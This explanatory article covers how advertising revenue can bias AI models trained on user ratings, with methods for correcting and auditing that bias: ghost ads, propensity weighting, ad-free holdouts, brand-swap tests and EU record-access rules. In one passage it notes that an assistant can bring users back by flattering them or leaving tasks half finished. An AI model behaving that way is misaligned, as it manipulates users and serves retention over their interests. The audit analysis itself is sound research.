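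That no longer works well, as Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer explained in *Ghost Ads* (2016), because modern advertising systems learn who clicks on what. They would show a luxury shoe advert mostly to people interested in fashion and a sea turtle charity advert mostly to people interested in nature, so the two audiences would not be comparable.

A ghost ad is a log entry marking that a control-group user would have been shown the withheld advert. For each user in the control group, the system runs a simulated auction that includes the advert. If the advert wins, the system logs a ghost ad and shows whatever it would have shown without the advert. On Google's display network, a website may reject the winning advert, so the researchers ran the same simulation for both groups and compared the users who were predicted to see the advert.

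They tried this with an online sports retailer that advertised to recent visitors to its site. Among 566,377 users predicted to see an advert, the campaign increased site visits by 17 per cent and sales by 11 per cent. Comparing everyone in the two groups would have required roughly 6 to 16 times as many users for the same precision. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017), in *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*, later analysed 432 such experiments and found median increases of 17 per cent in visits and 8 per cent in purchases and other target actions.

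An AI company could use ghost ads to measure how adverts affect ratings. Suppose adverts appear beside 10 per cent of answers and raise the thumbs-up rate of those answers by one percentage point. The average thumbs-up rate for all users would then differ from that of an ad-free control group by only 0.1 points. With ghost ads, engineers could compare just the answers that carried an advert with the control group's answers that would have carried one. They could then look for the full one-point difference, which would take about a tenth as many conversations to detect. The control group would have to see no adverts, whereas the retailer's control group saw other companies' adverts.

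The two groups are strictly comparable only up to each user's first advert. After that, an advert may change what the user does, which in turn affects the adverts the system would choose next. In a chat, the discount on accounting software might prompt the designer to ask about that program, and the system would then choose more adverts for it. Comparing only first adverts avoids this problem but may miss irritation that builds up over months. The simulation also has to treat both groups identically, which is hard in a system that engineers keep changing, and Google's version took three years to build.

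### Weighting the ad-free conversations

Recorded probabilities let engineers correct the ratings with a method called *inverse-propensity weighting*. Let q be the recorded probability that a conversation would have no advert. The estimated average rating without adverts is:

(1/n) × the sum of (rating ÷ q) over the ad-free conversations

Here n is the total number of conversations, including those with adverts. The formula works because each conversation has a probability q of being ad-free and counts 1/q times if it is. Since q × 1/q = 1, each conversation counts once on average, with the rating it would have received without an advert.

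Suppose that A and B are equally good answers and that 50 per cent of users approve of each when no advert appears. An advert raises approval by 10 percentage points. It appears with 80 per cent of A answers and 20 per cent of B answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approvals with an advert | 480 of 800 | 120 of 200 |
| Approvals without an advert | 100 of 200 | 400 of 800 |
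| Raw approval | 58% | 52% |
| Weight of each ad-free conversation | 5 | 1.25 |
| Weighted approvals | 500 | 500 |
| Corrected approval | 50% | 50% |

A reward model trained on the raw ratings would prefer A, but training it on the ad-free conversations with these weights would remove the cause of that preference.

The correction leaves only 200 of every 1,000 conversations about A usable. Chance typically moves an approval rate by about 3.5 points with 200 conversations, compared with 1.6 points with 1,000. If adverts appeared beside 99 per cent of A answers, only ten of the 1,000 conversations would remain, and each would count 100 times.

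In this example, a plain average of the ad-free conversations would also give 50 per cent. The weights matter when the chance of an advert varies between users. Suppose half of the people who receive answer A are about to buy and the other half are just browsing. The buyers see an advert 90 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of them approve when they don't see one. The browsers see an advert 70 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent of them approve when they don't see one.

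Of 1,000 conversations, 50 with buyers and 150 with browsers would be ad-free. The buyers would give 30 approvals and the browsers 60, so the plain average would be 45 per cent. Answer A would now look worse than B only because the ad-free conversations contained too few buyers. Weighting each buyer conversation by 10 and each browser conversation by about 3.3 gives 300 + 200 = 500 approvals per 1,000, the correct 50 per cent. The weighting adds further noise, because 200 unequally weighted conversations are only about as informative as 150 equally weighted ones.

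A few very large weights can dominate an estimate. In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) limited this by capping the weights, and also penalised candidate systems whose estimated performance was very uncertain. A cap reduces noise but brings back some bias. With a cap of 3 in the first example, A's estimated approval would fall from 50 to 30 per cent, so a careless correction could push a model away from products that advertise. Bottou and colleagues instead dropped the most heavily weighted pages and calculated how far off the result could be. Their method separates uncertainty due to too few pages from uncertainty due to too little randomisation, so engineers can tell whether to collect more data or change the experiment.

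### What the log has to contain

The weights work only if there is some randomness in when adverts are shown. In an ordinary auction the highest total always wins, so the same conversation with the same bids always gives the same result. If one kind of answer always carries an advert, it has no ad-free ratings to weight. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that learning can then go wrong even with unlimited data. The simplest remedy is to withhold 5 per cent of adverts at random. Every conversation then has at least a 5 per cent chance of being ad-free, and no weight exceeds 20.

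The system also has to store each probability when it makes the choice. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) call this "perfect logging" in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*. Without it, engineers have to reconstruct the probabilities later, and Dudík and colleagues warn that perfect reconstruction is rare in systems as complex as web search and online advertising.

To reconstruct or check a probability, engineers need a record of everything the advertising system used. OpenAI says ChatGPT's system uses the intent of the conversation, the advert's title, text and landing page, the advertiser's bid and targeting choices, and the user's general location and language. If personalisation is on, it may also use past chats and memories. Suppose the log leaves out past chats, and people who have been comparing software for a week both see more adverts and give higher ratings. The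 errors in the reconstructed probabilities would then favour advertised software.

Companies that never randomised their adverts have weaker options. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026), an overview of the field, recommends *instrumental variables*. An instrument here would be something that changes whether an advert appears but has no other connection with the rating. An advertiser's budget running out may not qualify, because Bottou and colleagues note that users and advertisers both worry about their budgets towards the end of the month, so the people asking questions then may differ too. The overview also recommends *sensitivity analysis*, which here means calculating how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn a result.

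### When the advert depends on the answer

In the medical example, the size of the stone came before the choice of treatment. But an assistant answers before the system chooses an advert to fit the conversation, and the user then reacts to both. The answer can therefore affect its own rating by influencing the system's choice of advert.

Randomly choosing which *answer* users see does not remove the bias. A perfect A/B test of A against B would still measure 58 against 52 per cent. That result would be correct for a product with adverts, where users do approve of A more often. But to teach its model which answer is better, a company needs to know how users would rate A and B without adverts, so it has to randomise the adverts.

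The system also has to calculate the probability of no advert after the assistant has answered. If engineers based it on the question alone, which is the same for A and B, they would use the average probability of 50 per cent and give every ad-free conversation a weight of 2. The formula would then give approval rates of 20 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B, which is far worse than no correction. Dividing by the sum of the weights, a common refinement, would fix this simple case but not the one with buyers and browsers.

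Long conversations are harder still, because an advert below the third answer may affect how the user rates the fifth, even if the fifth has no advert. Bottou and colleagues avoided this kind of problem by assuming that one page did not affect the next, and advised engineers to keep checking that assumption. A company could instead use only conversations without adverts, but if each of five answers separately had a 20 per cent chance of having no advert, only about one conversation in 3,125 would qualify. It would be much better to make one random choice about showing adverts, at the start of each conversation or for each user, and apply it throughout.

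### Why whole answers are harder to correct than adverts

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which causes a problem if a company wants to use an old model's log to estimate how users would rate a new model. In principle, the company should weight each logged answer by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. If the new model makes each token in a 200-token answer 5 per cent more likely, the answer's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Most other answers would have a weight close to zero, so a handful would determine the estimate.

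Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested reweighting logged answers on 4,961 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site, with GPT-5's judgements as the standard. They compared five systems, including a near-copy of the one that had produced the log. Even with more stable weights, reweighting put pairs of systems in the right order only 47 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would. The main reason was that the old system had rarely produced the kinds of answers the new ones typically give. Generating new answers and scoring them with a cheaper AI judge, calibrated on a small set of GPT-5's judgements, ordered pairs correctly 94 per cent of the time.

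Landesberg and Narayan thought reweighting might still work for small sets of choices, such as which tool an assistant uses. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) takes this approach, estimating probabilities for two decisions in each turn, the choice of tool and the style of the reply, and capping the weights at 50. It does not claim to capture long-term effects. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) also narrows the problem. It uses people's rankings of a fixed list of answers to estimate how often another model would put their favourite first.

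Showing or withholding an advert is simpler than any of these choices because there are only two options and the company controls the probability of each. The results for whole answers are therefore no reason to doubt the correction for adverts. But to learn how users would react to a new model, a company will usually have to generate new answers and collect new ratings.

### Combining predictions with weights

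Discarding every conversation with an advert wastes most of the ratings for A. The *direct method* instead trains a model to predict each rating from the conversation and whether an advert appeared, then uses it to predict the rating without one. This uses all the data, but the result's accuracy depends on the model's. Suppose an advert adds 15 points to ratings of A and 5 to ratings of B, but the model estimates 10 for both. A's estimated rating would be 4 points too high and B's 1 point too low.

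*Doubly robust estimation* starts from the prediction and uses the ad-free conversations to correct it:

estimate = average prediction without adverts + (1/n) × the sum of ((rating − prediction) ÷ q) over the ad-free conversations

Dudík and colleagues show that the estimate is right on average if *either* the predictions or the probabilities are accurate. In the example of answer A, the true approval without adverts is 50 per cent and the true chance of no advert is 20 per cent.

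| Predicted approval | Assumed chance of no advert | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 54% (wrong) | 20% (right) | 50% |
| 50% (right) | 40% (wrong) | 50% |
| 54% (wrong) | 40% (wrong) | 52% |

Even the last estimate is closer to the truth than the raw 58 per cent, but the result is not always this good when both ingredients are wrong. Dudík and colleagues caution that in practice neither is usually quite right. If an answer always carries an advert, the method also has no ad-free conversations to correct the prediction with. In Landesberg and Narayan's test, doubly robust estimation did slightly worse than the direct method, at 94.1 against 94.4 per cent, because the old answers mostly added noise. It should be more useful for adverts, where a company can make sure that enough ad-free conversations exist.

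Similar weights can correct for who gives ratings. People tend to rate answers they feel strongly about, so *CausalRM*, a method for training reward models, gives more weight to ratings with a lower estimated probability of being given. If users who dislike adverts rate answers half as often as other users, each of their ratings would count twice as much. The weights cannot recover the views of people who never rate anything or who have left because of the adverts. An advert may also change whether someone gives a rating, in which case engineers need to correct for that effect too.

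### Correcting the retraining loop

The methods so far correct the ratings in one log. Retraining adds another problem, because each model influences which products users see and therefore which ones they can rate. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) proposes a correction called *causal adjustment for feedback loops* (CAFL).

In their account, old ratings affect new recommendations only through the system's current estimate of each user's tastes. The system can calculate how likely it was to recommend an item given that estimate, so it can give more weight to ratings of unlikely recommendations. A further adjustment allows for systems that never recommend the same item to someone twice. Krauth and colleagues proved that the correction works on average under three main assumptions:

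- Each item had some chance of reaching each user at some point.
- Recommending one item does not change how people rate another.
- The effect of a recommendation on a rating does not change over time.

In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, CAFL reduced the average squared error in predicted ratings by about 9 per cent, from 2.001 to 1.818. The best earlier correction reached 1.896. CAFL also made predictions and rankings more accurate in two other simulations, though training on randomly chosen items usually did better.

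CAFL made recommendations to different users less alike in a simulation built from real film ratings, but in one adapted from the work of Chaney and colleagues, it made them more alike than the uncorrected system did. Training on random items also made them more alike in that second simulation. Feedback is therefore not the only thing that makes recommendations more alike, and correcting for it does not guarantee variety.

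These assumptions would fit an assistant poorly. When a reply lists four accounting programs, users can compare them, so mentioning A may well change how they rate B. If people come to trust A because they keep seeing it, the effect of a recommendation also changes over time. A larger limitation is that CAFL corrects for which items people had a chance to rate, but assumes the ratings themselves are unbiased. If a discount raises A's ratings, CAFL will learn the higher ratings. In the earlier example, where feedback widened a 0.05 advantage for A to 0.083, the correction could at best bring it back to 0.05. Removing the remaining 0.05 would require data on how users rate A without the adverts.

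### Simpler controls

A company may prefer measures that need no statistics. They differ in which of the four kinds of revenue-linked signal they stop:

| Measure | Direct signals | Proxy signals | Contaminated labels | Selection effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training only on ad-free conversations | Stops advert clicks, leaves upgrades | Leaves them | Stops most effects of adverts, leaves those of limits and prices | Often makes them worse |
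| Training only on a random ad-free holdout | Stops advert clicks, leaves upgrades | Leaves them | Stops effects of adverts, leaves those of limits and prices | Stops those caused by adverts |
| Keeping advertising data from training teams | Stops clicks and purchases, leaves upgrades | Leaves them | Leaves them | Leaves them |
| Using paid raters | Stops them in training | Stops them in ratings, depending on the instructions | Stops them | Leaves them if the questions come from logs |
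| Limiting the weight of user signals | Weakens them | Weakens them in training only | Weakens them | Weakens them in ratings only |

**Training only on ad-free conversations** is easy to explain and check, and a company that knows which conversations carried adverts could start at once. But ad-free conversations are not a random sample. On ChatGPT, they include more subscribers, more questions on topics such as health and politics, and more people who accepted lower usage limits to avoid adverts. The shopping questions among them would tend to be ones that no advertiser wanted, so the model would learn about shopping mostly from the people least likely to buy, as in the example where A's approval fell to 45 per cent.

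**An ad-free holdout** avoids this because the company chooses its members at random, but they must otherwise get the same product. ChatGPT's ad-free option on the Free plan would not work as a holdout, since users choose it themselves and get fewer messages and tools. If the holdout lasts for months, it also removes the effects of earlier adverts and keeps some users who would otherwise have left.

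The main cost of a holdout is lost advertising revenue. At the annual rate of $3 billion that OpenAI reported in December, withholding adverts from a typical 1 per cent of the users who see them would cost about $30 million a year. That is a small sum for OpenAI, but 1 per cent of users may produce few ratings of answers about obscure products. Instead of training on the holdout alone, a company could use it to measure how adverts affect ratings and then correct the ratings from everyone else.

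**Keeping advertising data from training teams** prevents the most direct leak, in which clicks or purchases become a reward for the chat model. But it leaves contaminated ratings in place, and engineers can't correct them without knowing which answers carried adverts. A narrower barrier would work better. A separate team could record with each rating whether an advert appeared and how likely one was to appear, but withhold the advertiser's name, the price and any click. The training team could then calculate the correction weights without being able to reward sales.

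The company would also need to keep those two facts for as long as it keeps the rating. If a user deletes their advertising history, the company would have to drop the affected ratings from training.

**Paid raters** who see only the question and the answer cannot react to a discount or a message limit. They are the best protection when rival products are about equally good and a little contamination could decide between them. But they cannot tell whether the software worked for the designer a month later, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that users' corrections contain information that AI models miss. The raters' instructions can also reintroduce a proxy, as when raters for Meta's social chatbot ranked answers by how engaging they were. If the company takes its questions from the logs, some users' concerns will still be over-represented.

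**Limiting the weight of user signals** reduces every commercial influence on the ratings without eliminating any. It also reduces what the model learns from genuine complaints. Someone could later raise the limit, and even a low one may not be enough, as Meta's experience with hearts suggests.

Most of these measures do not remove the influence of retention, because it can affect which reaction a company rewards, as it did at Meta, or which model it releases, as it did at OpenAI. A company could train only on paid raters' judgements, show no adverts, and still release whichever model brought more people back.

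Weighting does not solve this either. It can estimate how many users would return if there were no adverts, but an assistant can also bring people back by flattering them or leaving tasks half finished. To limit the influence of retention, a company has to restrict its use of the measure. For example, it could delay a release if return visits fell sharply, but never count a rise as a reason to release. The company would lose some useful information, and the rule would be hard to keep when a rival was gaining users.

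## How to test whether a bias came from revenue

Suppose an assistant recommends accounting program A more often than program B, and A's maker advertises beside the assistant's answers. The assistant might recommend A more often even without the adverts, since A may be better or may appear more often in the web pages that the model learned from.

An auditor has to ask whether the model favours A more than A's quality explains, and then whether training on revenue-linked signals caused the excess. Outsiders can often answer the first question, but answering the second usually requires the company's logs and models.

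### Measuring a preference for a brand

A *brand-swap test* shows a model the same product description under different brand names. Nothing else changes, so a consistent difference in the model's choices must come from the name.

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. One product had a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented ones. A model with no preference would pick the real brand about 10 per cent of the time. The three models picked it in all 670 valid trials.

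Small differences between the products were enough to overcome this preference. When an invented brand had clearly better specifications, the models chose the real one less than 5 per cent of the time. Chu and Hou estimated that the models would choose an invented brand half the time if its rating were 0.075 stars higher or its price 7.3 per cent lower. The preference was hardest to overcome in Claude. When the invented brand's rating was 0.1 stars higher, Claude chose it 22 per cent of the time, Gemini 83 per cent and GPT-4o mini 92 per cent.

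In a further 14,395 trials, the researchers varied each product's brand, quality and place in the list. Quality explained 82.4 per cent of the variation in the models' rankings, and brand only 1.2 per cent. Brand mattered mainly as a tiebreaker. Contaminated ratings would work the same way, so an auditor should test products of similar quality, because a test with one obviously better product could miss the bias.

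ChatGPT's adverts cannot explain these results, because GPT-4o mini came out in 2024, long before the adverts, and Claude has none. The more likely cause is what the models read about famous brands during their initial training.

Microsoft researchers Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a weaker preference in a different task in *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*. They took 2,000 real pairs of searches and shop adverts, replaced the advertiser's name with that of one of six retailers, and had GPT-4o judge how well each advert fitted the search. GPT-4o rated 14.6 per cent of the adverts as bad under the name of Retailer A, a large and well-known company, and 15.1 to 16.6 per cent under the other five names.

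Only 11.7 per cent of the adverts were bad matches with their original names. Swapping the name seems to make any advert look slightly worse, so a fair test compares swapped names with one another. The published percentages include undisclosed shifts to protect company data, but the gaps between names are real. The researchers ran the same 2,000 pairs ten times, which rules out random variation in GPT-4o's answers as the cause of the gaps. A different set of adverts might still give a different result.

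Wang and colleagues also retrained a model, which gives evidence about what caused its bias. They had fine-tuned Qwen-7B on 700,000 labelled pairs of searches and adverts, and it scored Retailer A 1.5 points above the average of the other five retailers. When they removed a random half of Retailer A's examples and retrained the model, the lead was still 1.4 points, but it disappeared when they instead removed half of the retailer's "good" and "fair" examples and no others.

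The mix of good and bad labels attached to a name therefore seems to matter more than how often the name appears. Adverts that raised the ratings of answers about A would change that mix. But even a drastic change, halving a retailer's favourable labels, moved the score by only about 1.5 points. Wang and colleagues also reported just one model for each version of the data, so chance in training may explain part of the shift.

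### The experiment a company could run

A brand-swap test on one model can't separate the effect of adverts from fame that the brand already had. A company could separate them by training matched models:

1. Randomly assign users to see adverts or not, as in an ad-free holdout, and keep the two groups' logs apart.
2. Take one *checkpoint*, a saved copy of a model's weights, from before any training on those logs.
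3. Train some copies on the log with adverts and others on the ad-free log, with the same settings and the same amount of data.
4. Repeat the training with several *seeds*, numbers that determine its random choices, such as the order of the examples.
5. Ask every copy the same shopping questions with no adverts present, and count how often it recommends the advertised products.

All the copies start with the same bias toward famous brands, so that bias can't explain a difference between them. If the copies trained on the log with adverts recommend advertised products more often than the other copies, by more than chance explains, the adverts caused the difference.

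If only 1 per cent of users are in the ad-free group, the other log will be about 99 times as large, and a model trained on all of it would differ for that reason alone. The company should cut the larger log down to the size of the smaller one.

The experiment measures the combined effect of everything the adverts changed, including ratings, follow-up questions and which users stayed. To find out how much came from ratings, the company could repeat the experiment, replacing both sets of user ratings with ratings from paid raters who saw no adverts. Any remaining gap would have come from the conversations themselves, for example because users had asked about an advertised program.

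This test would miss some commercial influences. To study the effects of message limits or prices, the company would have to randomise those as well. The test would also not detect any influence of retention on which model the company releases, because that choice comes after training.

### How many prompts and training runs

Suppose the models trained without adverts recommend A in 30 per cent of answers, and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 32 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where none exists, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The number of prompts for each model is:

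7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.32 × 0.68) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 8,400

The 7.85 comes from the two chosen error rates. The bracket measures how much the answers vary by chance, and 0.02 is the rise to be detected. Because the formula divides by the square of that rise, detecting a one-point rise would take about four times as many prompts.

The prompts have to be independent. Asking 840 questions ten times each produces 8,400 answers, but a model tends to answer the same question in similar ways. If the correlation between repeated answers were 0.5, those answers would give about as much information as 1,500 independent ones. Chu and Hou allowed for this by resampling whole blocks of related trials instead of single answers. Giving both models the same questions also helps, because differences between the questions then largely cancel.

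Comparing one model from each log, even on a million prompts, would show only that those two models differ. Two copies trained on the same log with different seeds would also differ somewhat. Suppose such copies typically vary by 1.5 points in how often they recommend A. With one copy per log, the gap would then typically vary by 2.1 points by chance, which is more than the two-point rise the company is looking for. The company would need about nine copies per log to detect that rise reliably.

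The 1.5-point figure is invented. A company could measure the real figure by randomly splitting the ad-free log in half, training a copy of the assistant on each half and comparing the two copies. Adverts could not have caused any gap between them.

### Why live comparisons can mislead

After release, users adapt to the model they get, so the two models soon face different questions. Comparing how often each recommends A to real users would therefore not be a reliable test, since the difference could come from the questions.

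*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) illustrates the problem with two models that draft emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90 per cent of routine requests. For difficult requests, the old model succeeds 30 per cent of the time and the new one 70 per cent. The new model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, which encourages users to try something harder next. In the second round, eight in nine of the new model's requests are difficult, compared with one in nine of the old model's.

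| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the first round | 90% | 90% |
| Success in the second round | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| Average | 86.65% | 81.1% |

The new model is at least as good as the old one at every task, yet it loses the A/B test. Li calculates that in the second round, the new model would have scored 4.4 points higher than the old one on the old model's mix of requests. The shift to harder requests lowered its score by 15.6 points, so it finished about 11 points behind.

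Two models that answer every question alike could also recommend a product at different rates because their users ask different questions. Suppose both models name A in 30 per cent of answers to "which program should I buy?" and in 10 per cent of answers to bookkeeping questions. The first model often ends its answers with an offer to compare products, so 60 per cent of its users' questions are about buying, compared with 40 per cent for the second. If the rest are about bookkeeping, the first model will name A in 22 per cent of its answers and the second in 18 per cent.

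Whether that gap counts as commercial bias depends on why the first model steers people towards shopping. If it learned to do so from revenue-linked feedback, a test with fixed questions would miss a real effect. An auditor should therefore report both the rate on a fixed set of questions and the change in what users ask.

Li's argument also implies that the opening messages in a live test are the most comparable part of the data, because neither model has influenced them yet. Experimenters often discard the first days, when users are reacting to something new. Longer conversations may not make the result more precise, because each answer affects the next question. In Li's simplified model, strong enough feedback makes the estimate noisier as conversations get longer.

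A count of recommendations does not depend on what users like, unlike the A/B tests that favoured OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update. But the problem Li describes still applies to it.

### What outsiders can infer

Outsiders can measure what an assistant recommends, but they need many answers. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, three times each. Across two ChatGPT answers to the same question, only about 18 per cent of all the products named appeared in both. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, the answers vary so much that one screenshot of ChatGPT recommending an advertiser's product is almost no evidence of bias.

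Researchers can collect thousands of answers cheaply through an API, but these may not match what consumers see. When identical questions were sent moments apart to ChatGPT's website and OpenAI's API, the answers shared on average only 12 per cent of the web domains they cited. The website did not show logged-out users which model had answered, so the researchers who made the comparison could not confirm that both answers came from the same model.

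Web search also makes the effect of training harder to isolate. If A suddenly does better, the model's weights may have changed, or a magazine may have published a favourable review. Through the API, ChatGPT's search returned about 37 pages per question, of which the answer cited about three. Auditors testing the effect of training should switch search off where they can.

Finding the cause is harder, and some obvious comparisons don't help:

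- **Free against paid plans.** If both plans use the same weights, training on free users' feedback will have affected the answers on both. Equal results would not clear the company. Different results could come from a different model or different instructions.
- **Before against after adverts began.** OpenAI has changed its models in many ways since February 2026, and A may have become more popular in the meantime.

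Comparing advertised with unadvertised brands is more informative. If recommendations of advertised programs rise from 20 to 24 per cent between one model and the next, while those of similar unadvertised programs rise from 20 to 21 per cent, the difference is three percentage points. Changes that affected both groups equally cancel out of this figure.

Advertisers differ from other companies in ways that could also produce those three points. They may have bigger marketing teams, which also win press coverage and rewrite product pages so that AI models will recommend their products. Chu and Hou found that adding invented clinical evidence to an unknown brand's description made it beat the famous brand 73 per cent of the time. The two groups also compete, so if advertisers take one recommendation in a hundred from other companies, the gap widens by two points.

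An auditor could also compare shopping questions with topics where OpenAI shows no adverts, such as health and politics. But a bias learned from shopping questions may spread to other topics, which would hide the effect. Companies also often train models separately to be careful about health, so a difference between shopping and health answers could come from that training instead of revenue.

A better check is to compare brands by when they started advertising. A brand that started only after a model had finished training can't have influenced that model through its adverts. If such brands show the same advantage as earlier advertisers, something other than the adverts is probably responsible. However, outsiders rarely know when a company stopped collecting the feedback for a given model.

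Outsiders could run a randomised experiment. A group of small software makers could draw lots to decide which of their products to advertise on ChatGPT, then compare recommendations for the advertised and unadvertised products after the next model came out. Buying 10,000 clicks for each of 100 products at $4 a click would cost $4 million. The result would show whether advertising made ChatGPT favour a product, but not how, because extra customers also write reviews that later models may be trained on.

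### The records an auditor would need

A full audit would need five kinds of record. The closest legal requirements are the European Union's, which cover some of these records much better than others.

| Record | Use in an audit | What EU rules offer |
|---|---|---|
| Which conversations carried adverts, and with what probability | Measuring how adverts affect ratings | Approved researchers can request exposure histories, but no rule requires a company to record the probability |
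| Which conversations and ratings entered each training run | Checking whether contaminated data reached the model | The Commission can order access to databases |
| Checkpoints, training settings and seeds | Repeating the matched experiment | The Commission can order access to algorithms, which might include these |
| A/B test results and reasons for each release | Checking whether retention or revenue influenced the choice | Researchers can request the test results |
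| Advertised products, with dates | Comparing advertised and unadvertised brands | A public archive of adverts |

Most of these powers come from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. In *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, Hajdari (2026) called this a first for an AI chatbot. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

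*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that OpenAI will then have to publish the archive of adverts and cover its advertising system in a risk assessment. The archive would let outsiders identify advertisers without opening thousands of chats.

Approved researchers can request much more. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples including A/B test results, what individual users saw and did, advertising prices and logs of changes to content moderation systems. A company's commercial interests don't automatically justify refusing a request, but they can lead to stricter security conditions. The research must concern a "systemic risk" in the EU. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues count risks to shoppers among these, but regulators have yet to decide whether a slight bias toward one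 accounting program over another would qualify.

The Commission can go further by inspecting a company's premises, demanding explanations of its algorithms and data handling, and ordering it to keep documents, according to the text of the act published by the Council of the European Union. Fines for breaking the act's rules can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

These powers may cover only part of ChatGPT. The Commission designated it as a search engine, but many chats involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment, but acknowledge that this argument may fail.

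The EU's AI Act also requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, and regulators have been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company must disclose whether it trained a model on users' interactions, and describe the services and types of data involved. The FAQ mentions no duty to disclose how many of those interactions carried adverts or whether the company corrected their ratings.

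The largest gap is missing records. Under the rules for researchers, a company can object to a request because the data does not exist. If OpenAI did not store which ratings users gave beside an advert, or deleted that information before training, researchers could not obtain it later. The Commission can order a company to keep documents, which could help with future models, but only if it gives the order before the records are gone.
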